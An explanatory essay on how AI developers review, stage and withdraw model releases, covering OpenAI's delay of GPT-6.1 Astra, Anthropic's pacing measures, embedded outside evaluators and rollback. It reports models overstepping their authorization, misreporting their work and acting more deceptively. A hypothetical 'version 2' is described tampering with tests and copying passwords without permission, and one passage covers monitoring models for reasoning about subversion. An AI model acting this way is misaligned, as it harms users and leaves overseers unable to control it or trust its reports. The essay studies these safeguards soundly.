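In September 2026 OpenAI faced a similar choice but delayed the release of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement by Saachi Jain that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks.

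Customers pay for persistence. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, by which OpenAI means giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A developer could keep almost any model within its authority by making it stop at the first obstacle, but nobody would want to use it. OpenAI seems to have treated staying within authority as a minimum requirement, so that better performance could not make up for failing to meet it. The nuclear rule on offsetting might have been more lenient, since persistence and overstepping seem to depend on each other.

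The public evidence consists mainly of Jain's descriptions. The statements that CBS News and NPR quote include no failure rates, number of tests or passing score. Jain had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI judged it partly by comparing the two. But outsiders can't tell how much worse it was, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests. OpenAI has less reason to publish a full report on a model it isn't selling, but it could still publish the tests so that people could see what the next version has to pass.

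The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update, since the company blocked a launch over behaviour even though the model had improved in other ways. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the announcement came a day before the company's annual developers' conference, which is a bad time to have no new flagship. But OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before, and it was under heavy scrutiny for its agents' unauthorised actions. Releasing a model that overstepped its authority could have harmed the company more than waiting. Because these circumstances were unusual, the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a rival were ahead and it were under little scrutiny.

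Jain also said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company, but sets "an extremely high bar" for shipping them to users. A model that misses that bar may therefore still be suitable for internal use, and a review just before public release would come too late to decide whether it is.

### Moving the review earlier

OpenAI began to review models earlier after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. In August it put its largest planned training run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". A small run can show that a training method rewards cheating before the developer has spent heavily on the full run, although some faults may appear only in larger models.

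OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each stage gives the model more access, and to advance, the model must pass a safety review of both the model and the safeguards around it. Once a model reaches internal deployment, employees can let it use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages and code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

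OpenAI is less definite about who conducts these reviews. Its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, whereas under the 2025 framework the group receives a Capabilities Report on every covered model. A company that reviews models at three stages probably can't send every decision to its senior leaders, but it should specify which ones must go to them. Otherwise, a team in a hurry could decide that its own model didn't need the group's attention.

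For version 2, the first review could take place during the training run. Reviewers would read a sample of rewarded attempts and stop the run if tampering was becoming common. In the second review, they would test version 2 on long tasks before employees could use it on the company's own software. A few weeks of internal use would then provide evidence for the third review, though employees are more skilled than most customers and have less reason to attack the model. If the developer retrained version 2 after an early review, it would have to repeat the behavioural tests.

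Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety and monitorability before using them in training, one of the measures Amodei announced on 30 November. If researchers found a cheaper training method that left a model's written reasoning unreadable, Anthropic could reject the method before any product depended on it. Much of the effect of this review depends on who decides which advances are significant.

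Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait does not apply to work on security, alignment and safety once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Developers increasingly use each model to build the next, which is one reason for waiting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* cites findings by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. A delay gives people time to find any faults in a new model before it writes code or training tasks for its successor.

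Fourteen days is short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The developer learns from a delay only if people test the model during it, so the exemption for safety work is useful as well as convenient. But the rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it might not cover an update like version 2, even if that update had learnt to tamper with tests and was about to write some of version 3's training tasks.

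Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic also postponed the first training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work is not satisfactory by then. CNA reports that the company has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

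### Commercial pressure on the people who decide

The company that judges whether version 2 is safe enough also earns money from releasing it. Amodei acknowledged in September that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. According to InfoCom's Greek news report, OpenAI said in a statement published on 30 November that pausing the training of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. It proposed common standards so that cautious companies would not lose out.

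The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. These conditions are serious, but if a reckless rival kept lowering its standards, OpenAI could keep lowering its own while remaining stricter than the rival.

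Pressure can also shorten the review. When OpenAI published this framework in April 2025, there were reports that it had cut the time for safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* quotes Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, who replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation saves time and doesn't necessarily make tests worse. But people, not automated tests, noticed that something was wrong with the flattering GPT-4o update, which came out the same month.

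In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company's culture put growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against these allegations. The lawsuit also gives the company a financial reason to be careful.

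A developer under pressure can change its policy instead of ignoring it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* gives an example from May 2025. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its ASL-4 level by the time one of its models reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted the last point but noted that the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning of ASL-4 abilities.

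Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends policies that companies publish early and then revise. He expects rigorous risk management to take decades to mature, and thinks critics should focus less on missing justifications and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve open questions. That long timeline is a good reason to let policies change, but it does not justify changing a rule just as it is about to delay a release. A developer could avoid suspicion of doing this by judging each update under the policy in force when the update's training began, unless the newer policy is stricter.

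Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research during the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In October, Anthropic agreed to let assessors from METR examine its models and safety practices, and they might be able to check the rest if they can see the training schedule.

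### When outside evaluators are called in

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company largely decides when to involve outsiders. It brings in third parties to test a model's dangerous abilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable testers are available. It treats outside tests of safeguards in much the same way, and its Safety Advisory Group may consult independent experts. In 2025 OpenAI reserved external red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for frontier models and risky new product features, so an ordinary update might get none.

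On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Depending on the assessment, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

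Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

A reviewer of version 2 would want answers to similar questions. For example, the developer's statement that training had not rewarded tampering would be much more convincing if outsiders confirmed it.

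In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes similar criticisms in an NPR report republished by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

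OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The rules on publication are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. The restriction on employees matters more, because a member of the training team with private doubts about version 2 would have an obvious person to tell in an assessor, but might not want the company to know about the conversation.

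The assessors' work also doesn't replace a release review. They are studying training and internal use over several months, and a developer may release several updates in that time. The announced terms cover what the assessors can see and publish, and publishing findings after a release is a weaker safeguard than having the power to stop it.

Amodei wants the law to let regulators block the training, internal use or release of frontier models. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposal but doubts that regulators could easily specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't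 game. Regulators would also have to decide which updates to examine, or they would soon face a long queue of harmless ones.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can reduce the harm from a wrong decision by releasing the update to a few customers first. Suppose version 2 copies passwords without permission once in 10,000 tasks, and that the assistant handles a million tasks a day. With 1% of customers, version 2 would carry out about 30,000 tasks in three days:

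expected failures = 30,000 / 10,000 = 3

chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A full release would produce about 300 failures in the same three days. The 300 clean trials before launch had only about a 3% chance of revealing a fault this rare. A limited release can therefore reveal much more than the developer's own tests, but only if someone notices the failures. If monitoring catches one failure in ten, the chance of catching at least one in three days falls to about 26%. The developer would then need either better monitoring or about a month of limited release.

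The small trial of the GPT-4o update did not reveal the model's sycophancy because OpenAI was not measuring it. Version 2's developer could make the same mistake by counting only how many tasks customers accept, because customers will usually accept software that passes its tests, even when version 2 has altered those tests. The first group of customers should also resemble the rest, because volunteers who like trying new models may supervise them more closely than other people do.

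A limited release, like a cap on use, gives little protection when a single incident could cause serious harm. If version 2 might help someone build a biological weapon, the developer has to determine whether it would before releasing it to even 1% of customers.

### Why a hosted model can be withdrawn

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can restore version 1 without asking customers to install anything. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. After two days of monitoring, it changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the model's flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

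To do the same, version 2's developer would have to keep version 1 ready to run, with enough computing power to serve everyone, and check that it still works with any tools and features added since. The person on duty should have the authority to start the withdrawal without waiting for a meeting. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has adopted a similar default for its research, where staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. According to IT之家, a central control can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

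Restoring version 1 would not undo any password leaks or fix faulty software that version 2 had already written for customers' projects. The developer would have to identify the affected sessions, warn those customers and help them check their code. It could do this only if it had kept adequate records, which some customers' privacy agreements may not allow.

A developer cannot reverse the release of model weights that people have already downloaded, because it cannot recall those copies. It can publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one. Responsible users may switch, but anyone who wants to exploit the fault has reason to keep the old weights. Stolen weights pose the same problem.

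A developer therefore needs stronger evidence to publish a model's weights than to offer the model from its own servers. It could first host the model for several months and correct the faults that customers find. It would still need worst-case testing like OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, and it should test the exact weights it plans to publish.
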